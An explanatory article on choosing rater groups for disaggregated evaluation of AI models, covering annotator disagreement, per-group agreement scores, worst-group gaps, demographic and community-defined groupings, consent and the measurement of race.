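# Choosing Rater Groups for Disaggregated Evaluation of AI Models

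## Scoring a model separately for groups of raters

Disaggregated evaluation measures how well an AI system performs for different groups of people and reports a score for each group instead of one average for everyone. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for it with a test set of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has an accuracy of 90 percent, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know that the system fails completely for group B.

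Barocas and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the correct answer to each case. Many judgments that AI developers want to measure have no correct answer. Whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe depends partly on who is reading it. Developers therefore ask raters, often crowdworkers, to label or score items such as comments and replies. When the raters disagree, an evaluator can sort them into groups and measure how often the model agrees with each group.

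### What a majority label leaves out

Researchers usually show each item to several raters and keep the label most of them chose. This loses little information when raters nearly always agree, but they often disagree about toxicity and safety. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an agreement coefficient of 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 for a safety dataset, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

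In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) examined whose judgments are lost when labels are combined by majority vote. For eight labeling tasks from three datasets, they compared each rater's labels with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. When the task was to spot disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. One dataset, on sentiment, also recorded the raters' backgrounds. In that dataset, White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference; the differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial difference is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27), so race explains little of why some raters disagree with the majority so often.

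A majority-label score can also hide a model's lower accuracy on items that raters disagree about. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained classifiers on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each marked by three raters as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. The standard classifier matched the majority label on 80 percent of the unanimous test posts but only 58 percent of the disputed ones, a difference that its overall accuracy of 69 percent doesn't show. Even the 58 percent overstates agreement with the raters, because it counts a match with two of the three as fully correct.

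In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated the label each rater would give most often if asked repeatedly, then compared the model's decisions with these individual labels instead of the majority label. They measured performance with ROC AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of toxic from harmless comments. Developers had reported 0.95 on a popular toxicity task. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a classifier that reproduced every majority label would reach only 0.73.

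Disagreement among raters would not justify grouping them if it came only from carelessness, and some of it does. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field, cite an experiment on four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. But carelessness is a poor explanation for the disagreement in HateXplain, where raters highlighted the words behind their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues found that among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58 percent had highlighted largely the same words. These pairs seem to have read the post the same way but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places. HateXplain has no information about who the raters were, so it cannot show whether group membership affects where they draw that line.

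In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) did collect that information, from 100 people who rated the same 150 prompts for harm. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained a real but modest share of the variance in the ratings (2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent once the analysis allowed for combinations of traits). Most of the variance was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain.

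### Raters, content and users

The ratings can be arranged in a table with one row per item and one column per rater. A group of raters is a set of columns. When the evaluator moves from one group to another, the items stay the same but the labels that count as right change. A group mentioned in the content, such as Muslims or women, corresponds to a set of rows, and the evaluator checks whether the model errs more often on some subjects than on others. The users affected by the model, who may have their posts removed or have to read what it lets through, may not appear in the table at all.

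The best-known disaggregated evaluations measure how well a system works for the people it affects. Barocas and colleagues cite a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems, all of which made more errors on Black people's speech than on white people's. Nobody disputes what the speakers said, so a low score means the system serves Black speakers badly. On a toxicity task, a low score for Black raters means the model's ratings differ from theirs. A model could agree closely with Black raters about other people's comments and still wrongly delete posts that Black users write.

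The three roles are easy to confuse because the same identity can appear in all of them. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) gives a toxicity model separate information about the rater's group and the group that the comment targets. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a study of toxicity ratings, instead classifies raters by whether the two groups match. A rater belongs to the ingroup for an item that targets the rater's own community and to the outgroup otherwise, so the same person can be in the ingroup for one comment and the outgroup for another.

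Evaluations also need to distinguish raters from users. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025), a framework for evaluating models on data with disagreement, does this by testing each model on people who supplied little or none of its training data. These "users" are still raters from existing datasets, standing in for the public. How well they represent the public depends on how they were recruited. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the rater pool differs systematically from the population of interest, the estimate is biased, both for subgroups and for the whole population. For example, ratings from a dozen conservative crowdworkers are evidence about conservative users only to the extent that the crowdworkers resemble those users.

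### Group score, worst-group score and gap

The calculation starts with single raters. For a rater r, let a(r) be the share of r's items on which the model's label matches r's label:

a(r) = (items on which the model matches r) ÷ (items that r labeled)

The group score of a group g is the mean of a(r) over its members, where |g| is the number of raters in g:

S(g) = (1 ÷ |g|) × Σ a(r), summed over all raters r in g

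A grouping is one complete division of the raters, for example by age band. It has a worst-group score and a gap:

worst-group score = min S(g), over all groups g in the grouping

gap = max S(g) − min S(g)

The group score gives every rater equal weight, however many items each one labeled. Suppose one rater in a two-person group labeled 900 items and agreed with the model on 90 percent of them, while the other labeled 100 and agreed on half. Their group score is 0.70. Pooling all 1,000 ratings would give 0.86, which mostly reflects the first rater. For the same reason, Lo and colleagues compute user-level scores for each person and then average them.

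Plain agreement counts all mismatches equally, so a model can get the same score with a group that finds it too lenient as with a group that finds it too strict. An evaluator needs to see the two kinds of error separately before deciding what to fix. Lo and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 instead of plain agreement. Precision falls when a model flags too much, recall falls when it flags too little, and F1 combines the two.

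### Each rater, the group's majority or the group's distribution

An evaluator could take a majority vote within each group and score the model against the result. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses majority labels for training, fitting a separate model to those of each demographic group in DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that raters judged for safety. Using these labels for scoring would hide disagreement within each group, which repeats on a smaller scale the problem that grouping was meant to solve.

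Resnick and colleagues show this with a simple case. Sixty percent of people would call each item positive, and the model always answers "positive". It agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time, so its score should be 0.60. Scored against the majority of three random raters, it gets 0.65 on average. With five raters it gets 0.68, and the score approaches 1 as the panel grows. This matters for disaggregated evaluation because the model would score about 0.65 against the majority of a 3-person group and 0.98 against the majority of a 101-person group, even if the two groups had identical opinions. The gap would be due entirely to group size. If the model is instead scored against each member individually and the scores are averaged, the expected result is 0.60 for both groups.

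This argument assumes that there is no single right answer. Resnick and colleagues hold that the evaluator should score against the truth when there is one and every mistake is equally bad, as when a scan either shows a tumor or does not. A platform could argue that toxicity is such a case if it believes its written policy settles every question. Resnick and colleagues reply that even such a platform usually considers an obvious mistake worse than a borderline one, and rater-by-rater scoring reflects this because the penalty for an error grows with the number of raters who would object to it.

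A third option is to compare the model's predicted probabilities with the distribution of labels in the group, such as 60 percent toxic and 40 percent not. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report on a research competition about learning from disagreement, describes scoring entries against both distributions and individual raters. Comparing distributions suits a model meant to estimate how opinion divides. Gordon and colleagues argue that it suits a moderation system less well, because a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, and even a model that predicts a 60/40 split perfectly will displease 40 percent of people whenever it sides with the majority.

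Predicted distributions of opinion should also be scored separately for each group. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) construct an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions correctly predicts that 50 percent choose A overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

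When a model is scored against each rater's label separately, a low score for a group may mean that its members disagree among themselves. If a group splits 60/40 on every item, no model that gives one answer per item can score above 0.60 with that group. Where all members labeled the same items, the evaluator can calculate the highest score such a model could reach by finding the share of the group that chose the most common label for each item, then averaging those shares. A group score of 0.58 is close to the best possible if that maximum is 0.60, but a serious failure if it is 0.95.

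### Four bases for grouping, and one example

Evaluators can group raters in four main ways. They can use demographic categories such as gender, age or race, or the values or political ideology that raters report in a questionnaire. They can separate targeted-group members, who belong to the community that an item is about or attacks, from non-members. Or they can use an algorithm to find rater clusters, groups of people who label items in similar ways.

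The choice of rater groups alone can change the conclusion about a model. Suppose eight raters label the same 100 comments, all about one community. They form four pairs, each with one woman and one man, and the two people in a pair agree with the model equally often. The agreement a(r) is 0.85 for the liberal non-members of the community, 0.75 for the conservative non-members, 0.65 for the liberal members and 0.55 for the conservative members.

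| Grouping | Group scores | Worst-group score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | women 0.70, men 0.70 | 0.70 (both) | 0 |
| Ideology | liberals 0.75, conservatives 0.65 | 0.65 (conservatives) | 0.10 |
| Membership | non-members 0.80, members 0.60 | 0.60 (members) | 0.20 |
| Ideology and membership | liberal non-members 0.85, conservative non-members 0.75, liberal members 0.65, conservative members 0.55 | 0.55 (conservative members) | 0.30 |

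An evaluator who groups raters only by gender finds that the model treats everyone alike, because each pair contains one woman and one man and the differences cancel. Grouping raters by ideology makes the model appear to fail conservatives, and grouping them by membership in the targeted community makes it appear to fail that community.

The bottom row uses intersectional groups, whose raters share two or more attributes. Conservative members disagree with the model on 45 percent of the comments, three times the 15 percent for liberal non-members. The gap of 0.30 alone does not show this ratio. Splitting groups further can never raise the worst-group score, because a group's score is an average of its parts' scores and at least one part must score at or below that average. With only two raters in each part, chance alone could produce a low score.

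Averaging the group scores would hide all these differences, because the average is 0.70 in every row. Lo and colleagues also compute a score for each demographic group and then average the scores within each attribute. For one model on DICES, the averages for gender, generation, education and race all fall between 0.388 and 0.401. These averages don't show whether the model does equally well with every group or badly with a few.

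The minimum and the gap show such differences, but an evaluator cannot tell from them which grouping to act on. Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness evaluations in this field report disparities without specifying what would count as fair. In the example, a developer who wanted the model to protect the targeted community would start with the members' score of 0.60, and one who had promised political neutrality would start with the conservatives' 0.65.

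## What the groups are for and who chooses them

In the eight-rater example, the worst-group score depended on the grouping. An evaluator who tries several groupings and reports only one can make the model look even-handed or badly biased. Deciding first what the groups are for removes much of that freedom, because it rules out some groupings.

Barocas and colleagues treat the goal as the first choice in designing a disaggregated evaluation. Their guide uses face recognition and similar systems as its running example, and its groups are made up of the people whose faces or records a system processes. The guide's questions about the goal also apply to raters. One is whether the evaluator wants to show that a disparity exists or to find its cause. Another is whether the evaluation concerns particular people who have already encountered the system or anyone who might. A third is whether the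 evaluation is confirmatory, meaning it tests a hypothesis stated in advance, or exploratory.

Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations to be exploratory. A confirmatory evaluation has to account for everything else that could affect performance, which is feasible only for a few groups. So if an evaluator sorts raters in a dozen ways and finds one low score, that result is only a hypothesis. To confirm it, the evaluator has to name the group first and then collect new ratings.

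### Four purposes and the groups that suit them

A developer who wants to find communities that a toxicity model harms would naturally group raters by membership in the targeted community, because members are more likely to recognize attacks on it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a framework for documenting crowdsourced labeling, cites research showing that women experience more sexual harassment online than men and that, among people who have experienced abuse, women are more likely to identify it as abuse. But relevant experience doesn't always follow identity. The paper also describes a study of Twitter images posted by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which local people with ties to the community labeled the images very differently from graduate students in social work, even though the students had trained for the task. An evaluator looking for harm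 may need to ask about raters' experience as well as their identity.

A company that wants to show compliance with anti-discrimination law has less choice. It needs the categories in the statute, such as age, sex and race, rather than rater clusters with no legal definition. However, rater scores are weak evidence of compliance, because discrimination law is mostly about what happens to the people a decision affects. For example, under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, it is a warning sign if an employer selects candidates from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. To apply that rule to a résumé-screening model, the company would have to group the applicants rather than the raters. Rater groups could only help it check whether the labels used to build the model reflect one group's judgment.

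When a developer wants to check that a model reflects a range of opinion, self-reported values or ideology are the best basis for rater groups because they capture what people think. Demographic groups are a poor substitute when their members disagree with one another. Raters don't need expertise for this purpose, and someone who has never thought about a topic counts as much as an activist. But the raters do need to resemble the population whose opinions the developer claims to represent.

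Researchers who want to explain why raters disagree can start by looking for clusters of raters who give similar ratings. These groups don't need a name or legal standing, as long as they predict how a member will rate something new. But a cluster only describes the disagreement, without explaining it, until the researcher finds something else its members share, such as a belief or a particular reading of the instructions.

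### Who settles the groups in practice

The evaluation team usually chooses the groups, often without being sure that it has the right to. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people at 26 organizations who worked on algorithmic fairness or related policy. Most were at for-profit technology companies, and about 80 percent worked in the United States. They described successful and failed attempts to use demographic data to check for bias. One manager said that "almost nobody feels like they have the authority" to decide which groups matter most.

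Teams often settled for the groups their data covered. Nearly every company that collected its own data had people's gender and age. Few outside employment, health care and parts of finance had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias, although interviewees in every sector considered race important. One interviewee said their team put gender first "because we can do something about that".

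Andrus and colleagues found several reasons for the missing data. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives extra protection to data on race but not on gender or age, and many companies avoided collecting race data even where the law might have allowed it. Company lawyers worried that evidence of discrimination would expose the company to lawsuits if it had no plan to fix the problem. Companies also expected the public to be suspicious of requests for this data. These obstacles concern data about users and customers, whereas an evaluator who recruits raters can ask them directly, so the shortage should be less severe. But the evaluator has no more authority than the manager had to say which groups matter.

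Within a company, policy and legal staff are best placed to contest the team's choice of groups, and they may use that position to narrow it. Some interviewees had found that a product failed a group, and the policy team then asked why they were testing for something that no policy covered. A substantial minority of interviewees had shelved work on such groups. Outsiders can contest only what they can see, and Barocas and colleagues note that development teams seldom publish their disaggregated evaluations. They add that outside evaluators have more credibility but usually see only a system's outputs. If a company releases each rater's labels and attributes, others can regroup the raters and contest its choice, but this creates a privacy risk.

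When a team recruits through a crowdwork platform, the groups it can assemble depend on the platform's screening filters and on who works there. Díaz and colleagues report that over 60 percent of US crowdworkers are women, whereas in most of the world crowdworkers are disproportionately men. In the Global South, educated young men from the upper levels of local society are over-represented. A country filter may therefore return raters from a narrow part of that country's population. An evaluator who objects to the filters can add a questionnaire or change platforms. Workers have much less power, since a customer can block those who send feedback.

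Statutory categories have the advantage that legislators chose them in public and courts can interpret them. But they cover only the groups that lawmakers have recognized as targets of discrimination, and they can become outdated. A manager in the hiring sector told Andrus and colleagues that the US employment categories, with six boxes for race and two for gender, date from the 1960s and don't work for many people. Legal protection also doesn't guarantee that a group will be measured. An interviewee in finance said that regulators did not enforce the ban on discrimination by sexuality because they knew lenders could not easily get the data. Changing a statutory list takes litigation or new legislation, which few raters could bring about.

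Raters who describe themselves in their own words can name identities that no list includes. The evaluator must then decide how to handle rare answers, because a group of one is too small to score. Putting everyone who wrote in their own gender into a single "other" group overrides their descriptions. Skipped questions also cause problems. At one company in the interviews, the "unknown" category combined people who had declined to give their gender with people who had never answered. Raters can correct their own entries, but they rarely see the rule the evaluator uses to merge them.

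When an algorithm forms the groups by clustering the ratings, the analyst still shapes them by setting the number of clusters, since a different number can split a group or dissolve it. Clustering can reveal a group that no questionnaire covered, but a minority too small to form its own cluster gets absorbed into a larger one. Raters can't contest a cluster they don't know they belong to, and other researchers can contest it only if the analyst releases the individual ratings and the code.

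### What affected people choose

Three studies by researchers at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu gave some of these decisions to people without AI expertise who could be subject to such a system. All three used a model that classifies loan applicants as good or bad credit, based on a dataset of 1,000 applicants and 20 features. The studies show which groups lay people want to protect, but they don't deal with disagreement over labels.

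In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 people for a process called EARN (Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate). In individual one-hour sessions, participants used an interactive tool to explore eight measures of fairness, ranked their top three and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. The researchers then assigned them to three teams of six, though one person missed the team session. They put people with similar preferences in different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate.

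The researchers had already chosen the groups to protect: applicants under 25, women and foreign workers. Participants could decide only how to measure fairness and whether to combine the attributes into intersectional groups. Thirteen of the 18 preferred to combine them. Conditional statistical parity was the most popular first choice of measure, with seven votes. It compares approval rates between groups among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect, such as job or savings, so participants who chose it indirectly brought job and savings into the grouping. One participant objected that age affects credit history, so comparing only people with similar credit histories could hide unfairness to young applicants.

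The first team relied on majority votes. The second accepted only unanimous decisions and got stuck, because hearing one another's reasons changed nobody's mind. The third held a debate that a few members dominated. All three eventually combined conditional statistical parity for intersectional groups with at least one measure of fairness to individuals, though they disagreed about which should come first. Combining everyone's preferences is an easy way to settle a disagreement about measures, but doing the same for rater groups would take more resources, because each added group needs enough raters to produce a score.

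In a second study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), participants chose the groups themselves by selecting features on which the model should not discriminate. Experts who use this dataset often check three: age, gender and foreign-worker status. The 26 participants in the analysis chose six on average, and between them they chose every feature except the amount of credit. Fifteen included whether the applicant had given a telephone number, and five left out gender. Four other people rejected protected groups as the starting point because they thought that the model should consider only an applicant's ability to repay, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis for that reason.

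Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, let 18 people define their own criteria as well. One participant chose to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas the usual practice with this dataset is to protect only the young. Of the 15 criteria that applied an existing measure, 13 concerned features that are not legally protected, such as having an unskilled job. Most participants thought about biases that other people might face. Five drew on their own disadvantages, including an immigrant who blamed their immigrant status for an earlier rejection.

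Together, the three studies are good evidence that affected people would name different groups from the ones experts usually check. Testing whether those groups would expose more harm would require comparing the model's errors using each set of groups.

### Which disagreements deserve a group

Lay participants can list many possible groups, so an evaluator needs a way to decide which of them to score. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, make a philosophical argument about when disagreement is worth preserving. They hold that developers lose knowledge when they suppress relevant disagreement, on factual tasks as well as matters of taste. In one of their examples, an evaluator spots a privacy risk in a system's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues miss the risk, and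 a majority vote would discard her answer as an error.

Fazelpour and Fleisher do not think every minority view deserves preservation, and they use standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, to identify whose views matter. The theory makes three claims. First, what people are in a position to know depends partly on their social situation. Second, a standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people develop by reflecting together on a form of oppression and resisting it. Third, people who have developed a standpoint often know more about that oppression than others do. The second claim implies that belonging to a group is not enough to give someone a standpoint. Some members lack it, and outsiders can acquire it by working with members. Adding more raters from a marginalized group may therefore add no insight while giving the evaluator false confidence.

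This has a measurable consequence for group scores. Imagine 20 raters from a targeted community, five of whom have campaigned together against harassment and recognize a coded insult that the model misses. The model agrees with these five on 50 percent of items. It agrees with the other 15 on 80 percent, the same as with non-members. The community's group score is then:

(5 × 0.50 + 15 × 0.80) ÷ 20 = 0.725

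The gap between members and non-members is only 0.075. Scoring the five campaigners separately would give a gap of 0.30.

The five are hard to identify. If the evaluator picks them out by their unusual labels, their low score results from the selection. The evaluator needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a rater's experience moderating a forum. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, civil society organizations and advocacy groups to find people with the relevant standpoint. But an advocacy group also attracts people who already share a position, so its members may agree because of how they came together. The paper also suggests asking raters for their reasons, which helps because raters who can explain what the coded insult means give the evaluator evidence that can be checked.

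The argument also applies better to some purposes than others. Fazelpour and Fleisher focus on how disagreement benefits knowledge and mostly set aside political reasons for including people. Their reasoning supports scoring the campaigners separately when the evaluator is looking for harm. But if the evaluator wants to represent the community's opinions, the other 15 members count just as much, and a score for the campaigners alone would misrepresent them.

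Fazelpour and Fleisher also object to the standard practice of having raters work alone, since raters who never meet can't learn from each other. Discussion has a drawback for disaggregated evaluation, because raters who have talked may no longer give independent judgments. An evaluator could collect labels individually, compute the group scores from those labels, and then let raters discuss the disputed items, recording who changes their mind.

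### Community control and its limits

One argument for letting communities define their own groups is that they know which distinctions matter. Andrus and colleagues conclude that involving people closely in how companies collect and use their data would help settle which categories are important. Some of their interviewees also expected people to share information more willingly with a company that put their group's needs first. A second argument is that community control would let people refuse an evaluation that puts them at risk. Barocas and colleagues point out that people may not want a disaggregated evaluation, whatever its benefits, because a dataset that records who belongs to a group can itself endanger them.

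But somebody has to speak for the community, and a few people can dominate even a small group, as happened when five people negotiated over measures of fairness. Real communities have factions, and the organizations an evaluator finds most easily may represent only one of them. Delgado (2021) observes in *Stakeholder Participation in AI* that practitioners still find it hard to assess whether a participatory process is inclusive or fair. Inviting several organizations and recording where they disagree would at least make the choice of spokesperson visible.

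Participation also takes a lot of time. The study by Luo and colleagues, in which people defined their own criteria, took about 95 minutes per participant, or more than 28 hours for 18 people. *EARN Fairness* describes negotiation among hundreds or thousands of people as an open problem and suggests choosing representatives, which again raises the question of who speaks for whom.

Communities that nobody thought to invite are harder to account for, because they have no chance to object. If an evaluator asks only Muslim and Jewish organizations to define the groups for a hate-speech test, Sikhs are left out from the start. Complaints can reveal some omissions. Several of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees used written feedback from clients and users to find groups that a system served badly, because checking every combination of attributes was impractical. Five attributes with four options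 each produce 4⁵ = 1,024 groups. An open question about identity in the rater questionnaire can also help, as can a cluster of raters that no recorded attribute explains. None of these methods can find a community that is absent from both the raters and the users.

These objections are reasons to limit community control, but there is still a strong case for sharing it. A community can reasonably decide how an evaluation describes its members and whether they take part. The evaluator remains responsible for choosing which communities to approach, and for the statutory categories if the purpose is legal compliance.

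### Consent and privacy

Raters who agree to label comments have not necessarily agreed to have their labels sorted by religion or sexuality. Díaz and colleagues advise telling raters, before they accept a task, what personal information it will collect and how the developer will store and publish it. Consent is hard to obtain afterwards because, as Barocas and colleagues note, existing datasets rarely include a way to contact the people in them. An evaluator who wants to regroup old data therefore usually can't ask permission or pay anyone for the new use.

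Raters can be identified even when their names are removed. If 500 raters each report five attributes with four options each, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and many raters will be the only one with theirs. Anyone who knows those five facts about such a rater could find that person's judgments on every item. Intersectional groups require this detail, so finer groups leave raters with less privacy.

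Some developers infer the attribute instead of asking for it. US lenders, for example, estimate applicants' race from surname and address, following the practice of a federal regulator. Many of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees were uncomfortable with inference, and one said that their organization would not infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent. Clustering can also reveal a sensitive attribute by accident. If a cluster turns out to consist almost entirely of people with one religion, the evaluator has learned the likely religion of any member who declined to state it.

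Keeping demographic data away from the people who build the model offers some protection. In the financial companies that Andrus and colleagues describe, engineers never see this data. A compliance team with special access tests each finished model and sends it back if it discriminates. This makes it harder to misuse the data or game the test, but it leaves engineers with little idea of what went wrong. Handing the data to an outside organization also has a drawback, because that organization then has to decide which groups matter.

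Even raters who consent may get little in return. Díaz and colleagues warn of "predatory inclusion", in which a project recruits marginalized people in a way that exploits them. In surveys they cite, median pay on crowdwork platforms was roughly $2 an hour. Raters chosen because they belong to a targeted group are asked to read attacks on their own community, so the case for fair pay and a content warning is stronger than usual.

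### What to write down before computing scores

*CrowdWorkSheets* lists questions for dataset developers by stage: formulating the task, selecting raters, choosing a platform, analyzing the labels, and releasing and maintaining the dataset. Several of these questions directly concern rater groups. Which perspectives did the developer favor, and how did it find them? Which perspectives did it consider harmful, and how did it screen them out? Does the rater pool include the communities that a model trained on the data will affect? Can raters withdraw their data later?

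Díaz and colleagues answer these questions for an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets labeled for toxicity. The developers recruit people who have experienced online harassment, aim for a balance of genders and reserve at least 10 percent of places for people over 65. They set no racial quotas because the raters come from several regions. To keep out members of hateful online communities, they also reject anyone who fails to flag certain tweets that the developers agreed were unambiguously toxic.

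That last step would distort a disaggregated evaluation. It removes raters because of their labels, so the raters who remain in each group agree with the developers more than the original recruits did. If one group loses more members than another, the gap between them changes too. The documentation discloses this step, and a reader could ask how many raters in each group were rejected.

*CrowdWorkSheets* covers the making of a dataset, so an evaluator who plans to compute group scores has to add the purpose, the exact groups and the scoring rule. A record for a hypothetical toxicity evaluation might look like this:

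| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the model misses attacks on Muslims; a gap above 0.10 delays release |
| Hypothesis | On comments about Muslims, the model agrees less with Muslim raters than with others |
| Groups | Muslim and non-Muslim, from raters' own descriptions; people who skip the question join neither group |
| Who chose them | The evaluation team and two Muslim organizations; one wanted a separate group for women who wear a headscarf, but the pool had too few |
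| Recruitment | One crowdwork platform, plus volunteers from both organizations, with the source recorded for each rater |
| Screening | Attention checks only; no rejections for opinions about toxicity |
| Consent | Raters agreed to this use of their religion and can withdraw until publication |
| Scoring | Mean agreement per rater; no published score for a group of fewer than 30 |

Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend documenting such decisions together, because a choice at one stage can undo another. For instance, volunteers from the two organizations may rate differently from Muslims on the platform, and the evaluator can check this only because the record shows where each rater was recruited. If the evaluator later tries another grouping, such as age, the record should give the date and mark the result as exploratory.

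## Grouping raters by demographic category

Demographic groups are usually the easiest to form, because many datasets already include raters' demographic information. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five existing datasets that all included raters' gender, age, race and education. Evaluators who recruit new raters have more freedom, but they have to decide what to ask and how to turn the answers into groups.

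### From questions to groups

The evaluator first chooses the axes, meaning attributes such as age or race. For a compliance check, these are the attributes named in the statute. For an exploratory evaluation, earlier data on the same task can guide the choice, because the most informative axis varies by task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports regressions that predict ratings from raters' attributes in five datasets. Age had the largest coefficient for toxicity, offensiveness and doctors' communication with patients, while race had the largest for politeness and chatbot safety.

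The next step is to write the answer options. A fixed list lets other researchers reproduce the groups, but lists differ. In 1977 the US government adopted a standard with five groups, one of them Hispanic. A 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity instead of a race, separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people choose more than one race. A Black Hispanic rater may therefore have to pick one label in one dataset but be allowed to give both in another.

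Raters then report their own demographic categories. For the doctor-patient data, the researchers recruited 594 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform, and asked the demographic questions after the rating task so that the questions could not influence the ratings. They aimed for about a quarter each of White, Black, Asian and other raters. Such quotas make the scores of smaller groups more precise, but the evaluator must reweight the ratings before using their average to describe the whole country.

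Some raters will choose "prefer not to say". Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues put raters with missing answers in an "unknown" category, but its members may have nothing in common. A better option is to keep their ratings in the overall score, give them no group score and report how many there are. If many people decline a question, the remaining groups represent only those willing to answer it.

The evaluator usually has to merge small categories, which removes distinctions. The chatbot safety dataset has a "gen x+" age category, which groups 50-year-olds with 80-year-olds. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reports results by race for only white and non-white raters. If Black and Asian raters differ from white raters in opposite directions, merging the two groups can hide both differences. The evaluator should therefore write down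 the merging rule before computing any scores.

Crossing the axes creates intersectional groups, which quickly become tiny as more axes are added. The 506 raters in the politeness dataset have 293 combinations of gender, race, age, occupation and education. The 589 in the doctor-patient dataset have 478 combinations of eight attributes. It is more practical to cross two axes that the evaluator has a reason to combine, and to recruit enough people for each resulting group.

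### What a question about race measures

Even a carefully worded question captures only one aspect of race. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that race is a social classification with several dimensions, and that researchers wrongly treat it as a fixed personal attribute. They adapt a list of these dimensions from earlier research on race:

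| Dimension | Typical way to measure it | What it may help to study |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question about how a person identifies | Attitudes, voting, political mobilization |
| Self-classification | Choice from a fixed list, as on a census form | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race | Interviewer's judgment from appearance or conversation | Discrimination, racial profiling |
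| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin color, hair texture and other features | Discrimination, differences in income |

These measures can disagree about the same person. Hanna and colleagues cite health studies in which how people described their own race differed from their medical records or death certificates. Self-description can also change over time. People who lose a job or go to prison, for example, may become more likely to identify with a darker-skinned group. Hanna and colleagues also cite a study that compared five measures of race as predictors of social inequality and found different results for each.

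The choice of measure could change a rater group's score in the same way. Suppose 20 raters identify as Latino, and eight of them say that most people take them for white. The model agrees with those eight on 80 percent of comments and with the other 12 on 65 percent. Grouping by identity gives Latino raters a score of (8 × 0.80 + 12 × 0.65) ÷ 20 = 0.71. Grouping by reflected race moves the eight into the white group and lowers the Latino score to 0.65.

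Both scores are valid, and which is more relevant depends on the evaluator's hypothesis. If the evaluator suspects that people who have faced discrimination recognize insults that others miss, reflected race is more relevant, because strangers discriminate according to what they see. Identity is the better choice if the evaluator expects shared political attitudes to matter. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures where possible and explaining the choice. Online raters can easily report both their identity and their reflected race, but recording observed race would require someone to see or interview them.

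Often nobody knows which measure a dataset contains. COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, is the subject of a well-known dispute in algorithmic fairness. The news organization ProPublica used county records to compare the program's errors for Black and white defendants. Hanna and colleagues report that the journalists did not know how the county had decided each defendant's race.

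### The case for familiar categories

Despite these problems, demographic categories have an advantage over statistical groupings because people already recognize them. If an evaluator reports that a model agrees less with women over 60, those women know the result concerns them. They can ask the developer for an explanation, and organizations that represent them can demand a remedy. Sex and age are also protected categories in many anti-discrimination laws, so the result may suggest where to look for unlawful treatment of users.

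People can also contest the categories. In 1960, the US census began letting people classify their own race instead of having interviewers do it, after the 1950 census had badly undercounted non-white people and under pressure from the civil rights movement. Hanna and colleagues regard racial categories as products of a history of oppression, but they oppose replacing them with "race-like" groups found by an algorithm. They argue that race affects how institutions treat people and that new labels would not change that.

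Demographic categories also let researchers compare results across studies. Shared categories allowed Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues to analyze 147,648 ratings from 2,614 people together. The comparison was imperfect because some of the original datasets used age bands and another used generations. Groups that an algorithm finds in one set of ratings are harder to compare, because they usually have no counterpart in another.

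A difference between demographic groups doesn't show that membership caused it, though familiar categories make that easy to assume. If the score for Black raters is low, the cause might be experience of racism, which some Black raters have had much more of than others. Hanna and colleagues note that public health researchers have increasingly shifted from studying the effects of race to studying the effects of racism. This is another reason to ask raters about their experience as well as their identity.

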